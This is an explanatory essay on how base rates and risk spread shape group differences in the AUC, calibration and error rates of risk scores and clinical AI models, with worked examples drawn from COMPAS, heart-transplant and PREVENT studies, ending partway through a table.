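# Why risk scores and AI systems rank or judge some groups less well: the part played by base rates and risk spread

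## Risk scores, base rates and the measures used to compare groups

*Identifying Predictive Risk Factors for Future Cognitive Impairment Among Chinese Older Adults* (Sakal, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three published models for predicting cognitive decline. Each had an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 means the model ranks people by risk no better than guessing and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. All three ranked risk more accurately among women, rural people and people without schooling than among men, urban people and the educated.

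A gap between groups in a model's measured performance sometimes means that the model works less well for some people. But part of the gap can also come from how common the outcome is in each group and how widely risk varies within it. Working out how much comes from these two features requires several measures that have similar names but behave quite differently.

### Risk scores, risks and thresholds

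A risk score is a number, computed from information about a person, that represents their chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a tumour being malignant, a borrower defaulting or a defendant committing another crime. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) used as a crude score for diabetes. It runs too high for tall people, so even this simple formula makes systematic errors for one group. A better score would be the actual share of diabetics among people of each height and weight. Each of the three models in the Chinese cohort uses a common method, adding up weighted items, such as age and the result of an earlier cognitive test, and converting the sum into a probability.

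The base rate is the share of a group that has, or will have, the outcome. Medical papers usually call it "prevalence" or "event rate". In the Chinese cohort, 337 of 4,047 people became cognitively impaired within three years, a base rate of 8.3%.

Risk spread is how much risk varies among the members of a group. Two groups can have the same base rate but different spreads. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two towns will fall ill. In the first town, everyone has a 10% risk. In the second, half the people have a 1% risk and half have a 19% risk. A score can rank people by risk in the second town but not in the first, where everyone has the same risk.

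*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the average of a group's true risks equals its base rate whatever information goes into the score, but the spread around that average depends entirely on the information. People's risks stay close to the average when the measurements are uninformative and move towards 0 or 1 as the measurements become more informative. A narrow spread in one group may therefore mean that its members really are alike, or only that nobody has recorded what distinguishes them.

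Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the people to whom it gives a 10% risk should have the outcome. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model's probabilities added up to, so its predicted risks were too low on average. A model can also be well calibrated in a whole population but poorly calibrated in the groups within it, because risks that are too high for one group and too low for another can cancel out.

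Acting on a score requires a threshold, the score above which a person (or, for a content filter, a text) is flagged. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, and women above it are candidates for more extensive surgery. This threshold flagged 578 of the 894 women, of whom 414 had malignant tumours and 164 had benign ones. Of the 316 women not flagged, 20 had a malignant tumour.

These counts give two error rates, each with a different denominator. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the threshold flags, here 164 of 460 women with benign tumours, or 36%. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom it misses, here 20 of 434, or just under 5%. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer cancers but cause more unnecessary operations. The choice of 10% reflects a judgement that the benefit of the right operation for a malignant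 tumour is nine times the harm of needless surgery for a benign one.

### An AUC counted by hand

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the two kinds of error against each other at every possible threshold. The AUC is easier to understand as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. With few enough people, one can find it by counting. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) describes doing this by forming every possible pair of one person with the outcome and one without, then finding the share of pairs in which the person with the outcome scored higher. By convention, a tie counts as half.

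In an invented example, Ana has a score of 60%, Ben 40%, Carl 30%, Dina 20% and Eva 10%. Ana and Carl later fall ill and the other three do not. Pairing each person who falls ill with each person who does not gives six pairs.

| Falls ill | Stays well | Order of the scores | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (60%) | Ben (40%) | right | village and city |
| Ana (60%) | Dina (20%) | right | both village |
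| Ana (60%) | Eva (10%) | right | both village |
| Carl (30%) | Ben (40%) | wrong | both city |
| Carl (30%) | Dina (20%) | right | city and village |
| Carl (30%) | Eva (10%) | right | city and village |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, whose AUC was 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall far below the 10% threshold. Conversely, if everyone in a population is given the base rate as their score, the scores are perfectly calibrated but the AUC is 0.5.

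The last column of the table is needed to compare groups. A within-group AUC uses only pairs of people who both belong to one group. The villagers (Ana, Dina and Eva) form two such pairs, both in the right order, so their AUC is 1. The city dwellers (Ben and Carl) form one pair, which is in the wrong order, so their AUC is 0. A cross-group AUC uses pairs in which the person with the outcome comes from one group and the person without it comes from another. There are three such pairs here, one with a sick villager and two with a sick city dweller, and the score orders all of them correctly, so the cross-group AUC is 1. The pooled AUC, which papers usually report first, uses all six pairs. Five are in the right order, which gives 0.83.

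Statisticians call what the AUC measures "discrimination". The guide *Developing clinical prediction models* (2024) explains good discrimination as separating people at high risk from people at low risk, so more of it is better. In law and the fairness literature, the word means nearly the opposite. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use it for adverse treatment tied to categories such as race, sex or disability. A sentence like "the model shows less discrimination among men" could therefore mean that the model ranks men less well or that men face less adverse treatment. The term "ranking performance" describes what the AUC measures and avoids this ambiguity.

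### Three patterns that look like one

People describe several different findings as a model "working less well" for a group. At least three of them are worth keeping apart.

Within-group AUCs continue to differ in new systems, as they did in the Chinese result. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) gives the AUC of a clinical prediction system called PRISM for each sex, age band and ethnic group. The AUC was 0.918 for women, 0.897 for men and 0.928 for patients under 40. Across the subgroups, AUC and base rate had a correlation of −0.78, so the system tended to rank patients less accurately in groups where the outcome was more common. The paper treats this as consistent with a difference in case mix (how the characteristics used by the score are distributed in a population), but not as proof of it.

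That caution seems right. The table counts the same patients by sex, by age and by ethnicity, so the subgroups are not independent evidence, and the confidence intervals overlapped in 20 of the 21 comparisons between subgroups. The pattern was also reversed in the Chinese cohort, where the groups with more cognitive impairment had the higher AUCs. A base rate alone can hardly explain both results. Sakal and colleagues suggested that in the better-ranked groups, people who became impaired differed more from those who did not, and that the models had more cases to learn from in those groups. The first suggestion fits Austin and Steyerberg's finding that the same model should rank better in a more varied population.

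**A good pooled AUC can hide a badly served group.** In the example of the five invented people, the score has a pooled AUC of 0.83 but fails completely in the city. This can happen in real data because a small group has little effect on the pooled AUC. If a group makes up 5% of a population and has the same base rate as everyone else, only one pair in 400 has both members in that group, so the score could order those pairs at random and the pooled AUC would barely change. It can also happen because mixed pairs can be easy to order. Where base rates differ, a score based only on a person's group will still order mixed pairs better than chance, even though its AUC within each group is exactly 0.5.

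Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, start from the concern that a model with a strong overall AUC can still differ sharply between groups in ranking, calibration or missed cases. They built an audit procedure to look for such differences and tested it on synthetic patients. Because the patients were synthetic, the results are about when an audit works and don't measure how often real models fail in this way.

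A risk score can have equal AUCs for two groups, or be well calibrated, and still have unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of violent reoffending to data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had used to criticise COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The new model ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but at a single threshold of 25% it had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Police had rearrested about 21% of the Black defendants for a violent offence, compared with 12% of the white defendants.

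An invented example shows how this can happen even when the score has no fault. Two groups each have 1,000 people, some with a true risk of 10% and the rest with a true risk of 40%. The score gives everyone their exact risk, and the threshold is 25% for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk | 800 | 500 |
| People with a 40% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Base rate | 16% | 25% |
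| AUC within the group | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 20% |

Calibration is perfect in both groups and the AUCs are nearly the same. But Group B has more people above the line, and 300 of those 500 will not have the outcome. Those 300 are 40% of everyone in Group B without the outcome. Group A has the opposite problem, since half of the people who will have the outcome are below the line. Which group is worse off depends on whether it is worse to be wrongly flagged or to be missed.

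The higher false positive rate for Black defendants does not show that the score is less informative about them. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this by making the score less informative. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger bins and gave everyone in a bin its average risk. This lowered the false positive rate, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

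These patterns need separate explanations, and fixing one can leave another unchanged. Moving a threshold changes the error rates but not the AUC. Rescaling one group's scores to improve calibration doesn't change that group's own AUC if the scores keep their order, but it can change how its members rank against people in other groups, and therefore the pooled AUC. Even an ideal model, one that gives each person exactly the outcome rate of people with the same recorded characteristics, can perform better for one group than another. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, found that such a model did not guarantee equal performance under any of the kinds of group difference they considered. This does not excuse any particular gap, because real models are not ideal and the argument assumes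 that the data are representative and free of bias.

A gap between groups can therefore have causes other than base rates and risk spread. The model may fit a group badly. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60% of the time, because the score took no account of sex. The data may also be missing or mismeasured, as when a model learns from arrests and police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, add biased sampling and populations that differ from the one used to build the model. Finally, there may be too few cases to measure performance reliably. Roy and colleagues note that, for missed cases, this depends on the number of people with the outcome in the smaller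 group, not the size of the group. An audit that finds no gap may simply have had too few such people to detect one. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a way to get usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

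## Why the same score ranks people better in some groups than in others

Suppose that a score for the risk of dying within a year uses only age, and that each extra year of age raises the odds of death by the same factor everywhere. In a town with residents of all ages, the people who die will mostly be much older than those who survive, so the score will usually rank a person who dies above one who survives. In a care home where everyone is between 80 and 85, the same score will do little better than guessing. It gives age the right weight in both places, but the care home residents are too close in age for the score to separate them well.

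Austin and Steyerberg turned this intuition into a formula for the AUC. Their formula does not include the base rate, but another formula, which holds for any calibrated score, does. Both are correct, and reconciling them shows when a group's base rate affects its AUC.

### The spread of a predictor

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. A predictor's log-odds ratio, β, is how much the logarithm of the odds rises when the predictor rises by one unit.

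Suppose that a predictor such as age follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) among people with the outcome, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Among people without the outcome it follows another normal distribution, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Pick one person at random from each set and subtract the second value from the first. This difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀². The pair is in the right order whenever the difference is above zero, so

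AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the two means are equal, the AUC is Φ(0), which is 0.5.

The formula becomes simpler if both distributions have the same standard deviation, σ. The denominator is then σ√2. For the numerator, Bayes' rule gives the odds for a person with a particular value x. They equal the odds in the whole population, multiplied by the height at x of the curve for people with the outcome and divided by the height there of the curve for people without it. For two normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of this ratio of heights is a straight line in x, with slope (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ². That slope is β. So μ₁ − μ₀ = βσ², and

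AUC = Φ(βσ² / (σ√2)) = Φ(σβ/√2).

The base rate determines the odds in the whole population, which move the line up or down without changing its slope.

If β is 0.1 per year of age, each additional year raises the odds by about 10%. The AUC is then 0.76 if σ is 10 years, but 0.64 if σ is 5 years, and β would have to double to bring it back to 0.76. Two groups can therefore differ in AUC because people in one group are more alike (a smaller σ) or because the predictor is less informative about them (a smaller β).

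Real predictors are rarely normally distributed both among people with the outcome and among people without it, so Austin and Steyerberg tested the formulas on simulated data. They gave 1,000 simulated people values from a single normal distribution, generated outcomes from those values, and compared the observed AUC with each formula's prediction. They did this 500 times for each of 1,600 combinations of spread, effect size and overall risk. Both formulas were very accurate until the predicted AUC reached between 0.80 and 0.90. The errors generally grew as the predictor's distributions in these two groups became more lopsided. When the predictor was not normal even in the whole population, the predictions were best for evenly spread values and worst for log-normal ones, which have a long tail of high values.

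Austin and Steyerberg also tried the formulas on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario hospitals. A model that predicted death within 30 days from age alone had an AUC of 0.759. The unequal-variance formula predicted 0.760 and the equal-variance formula 0.790. The second formula's error of 0.03 matters when comparing groups, because many of the gaps that need explaining are about that size. Both formulas were close for a model with more than 30 predictors, predicting 0.849 and 0.855 when the actual AUC was 0.853. This is probably because a weighted sum of many predictors is closer to normally distributed than age is.

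For a model of this kind, the "predictor" in the formula is the weighted sum, which is the model's estimate of each person's log odds. If the model's weights are right for a group, β is 1 and the AUC depends only on how widely the log odds vary within that group. If β is below 1, the model exaggerates the differences between the group's members.

### The spread of risk

The other formula needs no bell curves, only a calibrated score.

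Two people drawn at random from a group have risks h and l, where h is the higher. The pair counts towards the AUC only if exactly one of them has the outcome. The probability that only the higher-risk person has it is h(1 − l), and in that case the score ranks the pair correctly. The probability that only the lower-risk person has it is l(1 − h), and then the ranking is wrong. The first probability exceeds the second by h − l. Averaged over all pairs, the chance of a correct ranking therefore exceeds the chance of a wrong one by Δ, the average difference in risk between two random members of the group.

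The chance that exactly one of two random people has the outcome is 2π(1 − π), where π is the base rate. Dividing Δ by this gives the excess of right over wrong orders among the pairs that count, and half of that excess is the amount by which the AUC exceeds 0.5. Tied pairs cause no trouble, since they add nothing to Δ and count as half. So

AUC = 1/2 + Δ / (4π(1 − π)).

Sadatsafavi, Lee and Petkau (2024), in *Identification of distributions for risks based on the first moment and c-statistic*, proved a result for smooth distributions that rearranges to this identity. They showed that the average risk and the AUC, the two figures that most papers report, are enough to recover the distribution of risks if it belongs to one of the standard two-parameter families.

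The identity also makes the AUC easier to interpret. A perfect model would give everyone a risk of either 0 or 100%, and the risks of two random people would then differ by 2π(1 − π) on average. *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models* (Wu and Lee, 2014) uses this to interpret the Gini index, which equals twice the AUC minus one, as the share of a perfect model's average difference that a real model achieves. One of the paper's simulated models had an AUC of 0.822, so it achieved 64.4% of that difference.

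Three invented groups, separate from the two in the earlier threshold example, show how the base rate and the spread each affect the AUC. Half the people in each group are at low risk and half at high risk, and everyone's score equals their exact risk.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high risk | 2% and 18% | 6% and 14% | 22% and 38% |
| Base rate (π) | 10% | 10% | 30% |
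| Average difference in risk (Δ) | 8 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| 4π(1 − π) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Two random members of Group A have the same risk half the time and differ by 16 percentage points the other half, so Δ is 8 points. Counting pairs confirms the AUC. Among 1,000 members, 10 of the 500 low-risk people and 90 of the 500 high-risk people have the outcome. They form 90,000 pairs with the 900 people who don't. The score orders 44,100 of these pairs correctly and 4,100 wrongly, and the other 41,800 are ties. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives 65,000 out of 90,000, or 0.72.

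Groups A and B have the same base rate, so their gap of 0.11 comes entirely from risk spread. Groups A and C have the same Δ, so their gap of 0.13 comes from the base rate. The score is perfectly calibrated in all three groups, and no better score is possible without new information about their members.

*Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) gives a more extreme version of the contrast between A and C. The AUC is 0.668 if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, but 0.507 if they are spread evenly between 49% and 51%. Both ranges are two percentage points wide, but a person at 2% has many times the risk of a person near zero, while a person at 51% has almost the same risk as a person at 49%.

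The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. In the simulations in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, the AUC was 0.83 when risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 0.80 when the number of people fell steadily as risk rose, and only 0.67 when the distribution was bell-shaped, with most people near the middle. The identity gives the same values for the first two distributions. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) gives an approximation based on the standard deviation (SD) of risk: AUC ≈ 0.5 + 0.28 × SD / [π(1 − π)]. This approximation is too high when risks are very widely spread.

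The identity also applies to scores that are not calibrated, if each score is replaced with the outcome rate observed among people with that score. This replacement does not change the AUC as long as higher scores still go with higher rates. But a small Δ may then reflect a model with the wrong weights for the group, as well as similar people or missing measurements. Telling these causes apart takes further evidence, such as the model-based AUC, which is the AUC a model would reach in a group if its predicted risks were exactly right there.

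Heart transplants are a real case resembling A and B. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for predicting death within a year of a transplant, on 9,255 recipients. Death rates among White, Black and Hispanic recipients were within half a percentage point of each other, but every model ranked Black recipients less well than White ones, with AUCs lower by 0.030 to 0.069. The identity supports Pigot and colleagues' conclusion that the base rate did not cause the gap, but it also leaves risk spread as a possible cause. At the overall death rate of 9.3%, the AUC falls from 0.64 to 0.59 if the average difference in risk narrows from about 4.7 points to about 3.0, a change that would be hard to notice without looking for it.

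Another possible explanation is a weaker link between score and outcome (a lower β). In one of the eight models, β was 0.40 among Black recipients and 0.83 among White recipients. This is weak evidence, though, because only three of the 112 calibration tests that Pigot and colleagues ran gave a significant result, fewer than one would expect by chance. Because the gap appeared in every model, they suspect it comes from the predictors and the patient population rather than from how any particular model was built.

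### When the base rate affects the AUC

Many researchers treat the AUC as unaffected by the base rate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), for example, classifies accuracy as dependent on the base rate and the AUC as independent of it. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* makes the same point about credit ratings, where the AUC depends on how scores are distributed among defaulters and non-defaulters but not on the overall default rate. Yet Stern found the AUC to be "highly dependent" on average risk. Two changes to Group A show how both views can be right.

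The first change replaces each person in Group A who has the outcome with nine copies, which raises the base rate from 10% to 50%. Every count of pairs is now nine times as large, so the proportions are the same and the AUC is still 0.72. The score is no longer calibrated, because 66% of the people with a score of 18% now have the outcome. The identity still holds for the new risks. The average difference between two people's risks has risen from 8 points to 22, which offsets the effect of the higher base rate on the AUC.

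The second change starts from the original group and adds high-risk people until they make up 90% of it, without changing anyone's risk. The base rate rises from 10% to about 16%. The score is still perfectly calibrated, but most people are now at the same risk, and the AUC drops to 0.55.

How a change in the base rate affects the AUC depends on what stays fixed. If the distribution of scores stays the same both among people with the outcome and among people without it, the AUC stays the same. If instead the link from characteristics to risk stays fixed, those distributions generally change. Tasche (2009) shows why for credit scores in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*. The frequency of a score among defaulters equals its frequency among all borrowers, multiplied by the default risk at that score and divided by the overall default rate. A different mix of borrowers therefore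 produces a different distribution of scores among defaulters.

The base rate appears in one formula and not the other because Austin and Steyerberg's formula measures spread in log odds, while Δ is in percentage points. A 16-point gap multiplies the odds by nearly 11 in Group A (from 2% to 18%) but only by about 2.2 in Group C (from 22% to 38%). In Group B, the high-risk half has about 2.6 times the odds of the low-risk half. Ranked by these odds ratios, the groups are in the order A, B, C, the same as by AUC. For rare outcomes, the two formulas give nearly the same AUC. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* compares a standard curve of income inequality with the curve behind the AUC, and shows that the two enclose the same area when incomes are log-normal and the predictor is normal with equal variances. Risks are close to log-normal when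 the outcome is rare and the log odds are normally distributed, so the inequality of risk then gives nearly the same AUC as Austin and Steyerberg's formula.

Researchers sometimes reweight their data to remove the effect of the base rate, but giving every case the same extra weight is equivalent to copying the cases, which leaves the AUC unchanged apart from sampling error. *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that detect cancer in scans, uses a "balanced" AUC to compare groups in which tumours are more or less common. It gives people with and without tumours equal total weight. This weighting cannot correct for a difference in risk spread.

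### Prognosis and diagnosis

van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, uses the direction of cause and effect to work out what is likely to stay fixed. A general practice and a specialist hospital see different mixes of patients. The paper treats a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

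In prognosis, the patient's characteristics usually help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol do with heart attacks. A hospital may see older patients than a general practice, but two patients with the same characteristics should have the same risk in either place. A model perfectly calibrated in one setting will then be calibrated in the other, but its AUC will usually change, as Group A's did when more high-risk people joined.

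In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the symptoms. A heart attack already under way, for example, produces chest pain and an abnormal heart trace. If one hospital sees more heart attacks than another but they produce the same symptoms at both, the distribution of scores stays the same both among people with the disease and among people without it. The AUC therefore stays the same but calibration fails, as in the example with the nine copies.

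The paper illustrates this with simulated patients in three settings. For diagnosis, a symptom follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean one unit higher in the sick than in the healthy. Austin and Steyerberg's formula gives an AUC of 0.76 whether 20%, 33% or 50% of the patients are sick. For prognosis, the settings differ in their distributions of risk, and the identity gives these approximate results:

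| Prognosis setting | Base rate | Average difference in risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 6.5 points | 0.70 |
| General practice | 33% | 13.3 points | 0.65 |
| Hospital | 33% | 9.6 points | 0.61 |

General practice and the hospital have the same base rate, so the hospital's lower AUC comes entirely from its narrower spread of risk. Screening has the smallest average difference in risk but the highest AUC, because 6.5 points is a large difference when the average risk is only 9%. In prognosis, the AUC could stay the same if shifts in different parts of the risk distribution offset each other, but that would be a coincidence.

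Evidence from real models is consistent with this theory but weak. van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 studies that had tested existing heart-disease models on new patients, and compared each AUC with the one in the model's original study. The relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 studies tested diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so van Amsterdam could test only half of the theory.

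The labels "prognosis" and "diagnosis" are also only a rough guide. Predicting whether a borrower will default is a kind of prognosis, because it concerns the future. But Tasche's method for updating default risks assumes that scores keep their distributions among defaulters and non-defaulters while the overall default rate changes, which is the pattern van Amsterdam expects in diagnosis. Tasche considers this assumption reasonable if the data are fairly recent or if the ratings were designed to hold through the whole economic cycle. Some predictors are also neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, and if smoking is more common in one place than another, neither the AUC nor calibration will necessarily carry over.

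Diagnostic tests can also perform differently from place to place because most diseases come in degrees. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease that people have if a trait, such as blood glucose, is above a cut-off. The test measured the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassified people near the cut-off. When 20% of people had the disease and the trait followed a single bell curve, the test detected 85% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of people without the disease. When 20% still had the disease but people fell into two separate clusters, one clearly ill and one clearly well, the figures were 98% and 99%. For the same reason, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where more of the pregnancies are at a very early stage.

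In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how error rates vary with prevalence in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. Where the disease was more common, tests tended to miss fewer of the people who had it but wrongly flag more of those who didn't. Error rates are therefore not fixed properties of a test, but this pattern doesn't establish that the AUC changes, because lowering the threshold for a positive result would also produce it.

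Pfohl and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to groups within one population. Men and women may differ in their characteristics but have the same risk whenever those characteristics are the same. Their AUCs can then differ for the reason van Amsterdam gives for prognosis, and the difference in characteristics accounts for the gap. Alternatively, the outcome may be more common in one group, but people with the outcome may have the same mix of characteristics in both groups, as may people without it. A score that ignores group membership will then have the same AUC in both. Often neither condition holds, and the same characteristics carry different risks in different groups. Even then, if each group had the best predictions the data allow, any remaining gap would come from how the predicted risks are distributed in each group. By the identity, the AUC depends on that distribution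 only through the base rate and Δ, so two groups can have the same AUC despite different base rates, or very different AUCs despite the same base rate.

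## How a pooled figure can hide failure within groups

A score can have a pooled AUC of 0.72 and still rank people within every group no better than guessing, because many of the pairs counted in a pooled AUC contain people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-group AUC to measure how well a score orders these mixed pairs. Because the person with the outcome can come from either group, any two groups have two cross-group AUCs, and these can differ widely.

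### The weights in a pooled AUC

Let p₁(A) be the share of people with the outcome who belong to Group A, and p₀(A) the share of people without the outcome who belong to it. If one person is drawn at random from those with the outcome and another from those without it, the chance that both come from Group A is p₁(A) × p₀(A). The same reasoning covers the other three combinations, so

pooled AUC = p₁(A)p₀(A) × AUC(A) + p₁(B)p₀(B) × AUC(B) + p₁(A)p₀(B) × AUC(A, B) + p₁(B)p₀(A) × AUC(B, A).

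Here AUC(A) is the within-group AUC of Group A, and AUC(A, B) is the cross-group AUC for pairs in which the person with the outcome is from Group A and the person without it is from Group B. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) gives the formula in this form. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on the groups' sizes and base rates. A pooled AUC can get more than half its weight from cross-group pairs, whereas an average pass rate in a language-model test combines only within-group results.

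In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 members each. The outcome occurs in 5% of the low-risk group and 30% of the high-risk group. The score gives each person only their group's base rate. Across both groups, 350 people have the outcome and 1,650 do not, so there are 577,500 ways to pair someone who has it with someone who doesn't.

| Person with the outcome | Person without it | Pairs | Weight | AUC |
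|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | Low-risk group | 285,000 | 49% | 1 |
| High-risk group | High-risk group | 210,000 | 36% | 0.5 |
| Low-risk group | Low-risk group | 47,500 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Low-risk group | High-risk group | 35,000 | 6% | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.72, and the identity for calibrated scores gives the same value. For comparison, a model that Kallus and Zhou trained on the COMPAS data had a pooled AUC of 0.74. The invented score is also perfectly calibrated, but a clinic with room for only 200 members of the high-risk group would have to choose them at random. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of score in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* to argue that calibration is not enough, because a model that returns only base rates provides little knowledge about anyone's risk.

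The last row of the table shows a different failure. The score wrongly orders every pair in which a member of the low-risk group has the outcome and a member of the high-risk group does not. This barely affects the pooled AUC because such pairs are rare. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) proved a similar formula for the concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC for outcomes with dates. The index is the chance that, of two people, the one who has the event first also has the higher score. They point out that if one group generally survives longer, few pairs have a member of that group dying before a member of the other, so a model can rank those pairs badly and still have a good overall figure.

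Computing the AUC within each group reveals when a score is based only on the groups' base rates. It is much less clear whether one should also compare the cross-group AUCs and treat a gap between them as a sign of unfairness.

### Cross-group gaps from an exact score

Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS model predicted violent reoffending and was well calibrated for both Black and white defendants. Its within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). But when a white defendant who reoffended was paired with a Black defendant who did not, the model ranked the reoffender as riskier only 60% of the time. The figure was 81% when the reoffender was Black and the other defendant was white. Kallus and Zhou call this a "cross-group accuracy inequity" that comparing within-group AUCs does not capture.

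A score that equals each person's exact risk can produce almost the same pattern. In the earlier threshold example, everyone's risk was either 10% or 40%. Groups A and B had base rates of 16% and 25%, and within-group AUCs of 0.68 and 0.70. The cross-group AUC was 0.83 when the person with the outcome was from Group B, but 0.55 when that person was from Group A.

This happens because only half of the people who fell ill in Group A had a 40% risk, compared with 80% of those in Group B. Among people who stayed well, 14% in Group A and 40% in Group B had that risk. A person from Group A who fell ill therefore often had a lower score than a person from Group B who stayed well. The AUC counts each such pair as an error, even though both scores can be correct when some people at low risk fall ill and many at high risk don't.

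A cross-group gap is not by itself evidence of unfairness, because when base rates differ, a calibrated score will usually have one unless it predicts perfectly. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating the gap as a wrong in such cases assumes that randomly chosen innocent people from each group should face similar risks of being misranked, whatever their group's rate of offending. The reviewers raised the same objection. The NeurIPS (2019) summary of their discussion calls it a potential weakness but not a fatal one, partly because the paper never presents the measure as superior to others.

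Closing the gap can also make a group's risk scores less accurate. Kallus and Zhou rescaled one group's scores in the COMPAS model until the cross-group AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.724 and 0.716. The pooled AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730, but the original scores were well calibrated, so the rescaled scores no longer matched that group's risk. Kallus and Zhou use the exercise to illustrate how much distortion equality would require, and doubt that adjustment is the right response.

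Cross-group AUCs can still detect a uniform shift in one group's scores, which within-group AUCs miss. Adding the same amount to every man's score, for example, leaves both within-group AUCs unchanged but moves men up relative to women. *Towards Fair Predictions* shows that this raises concordance for pairs in which the man has the event first and lowers it for pairs in which the woman does.

*Towards Fair Predictions* uses the example of models that predict death among 7,874 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 or over. When a man died before a woman, a standard survival model that included sex as a predictor ranked the pair correctly 80% of the time, but only 43% of the time when the woman died first. Without sex as a predictor, the figures were 64% and 63%, and the figures for pairs of the same sex hardly changed. The paper treats the large gap as a disadvantage for women, who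 would be placed too low in a queue for preventive care.

That reading may be right, but the numbers don't establish it. The model presumably gave men higher scores because men in the data died sooner than women with similar measurements. Leaving sex out would then make the predicted risks too high for women and too low for men, as happened with COMPAS in Broward County. Choosing between the two models requires calibration figures for each sex, which a cross-group gap can't replace.

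### The PREVENT heart-risk equations

The same difficulty affects a larger evaluation by the same research group at Duke University, *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used PREVENT, a published set of American Heart Association equations that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. They applied the equations to US health records to predict atherosclerotic disease, which includes most heart attacks and many strokes. The test set had 166,088 people with an average age of 54, of whom 2,934 (1.8%) had an event during an average follow-up of about seven years.

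The paper proposes a "group-level" measure that uses every pair with at least one member from the group, including within-group pairs and both kinds of mixed pairs. One advantage is simplicity, since three groups have only three group-level values, compared with nine within-group and cross-group values.

The main argument for the measure is that clinics usually apply one threshold to everyone, so a patient's score counts as high or low relative to the whole population, not just patients with the same insurance or ethnicity. A within-group AUC cannot show whether a group's scores are too low compared with everyone else's, and Wang and colleagues call it potentially "woefully incomplete" as a measure of fairness. Kallus and Zhou also point out that the law often forbids different thresholds for different groups.

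Wang and colleagues calculated two versions of each measure. The yes/no version is an AUC, which is based only on whether a person had an event. The time-to-event version is a concordance index, which also takes the date of the event into account.

| Group | Within group, yes/no | Group level, yes/no | Within group, time-to-event | Group level, time-to-event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
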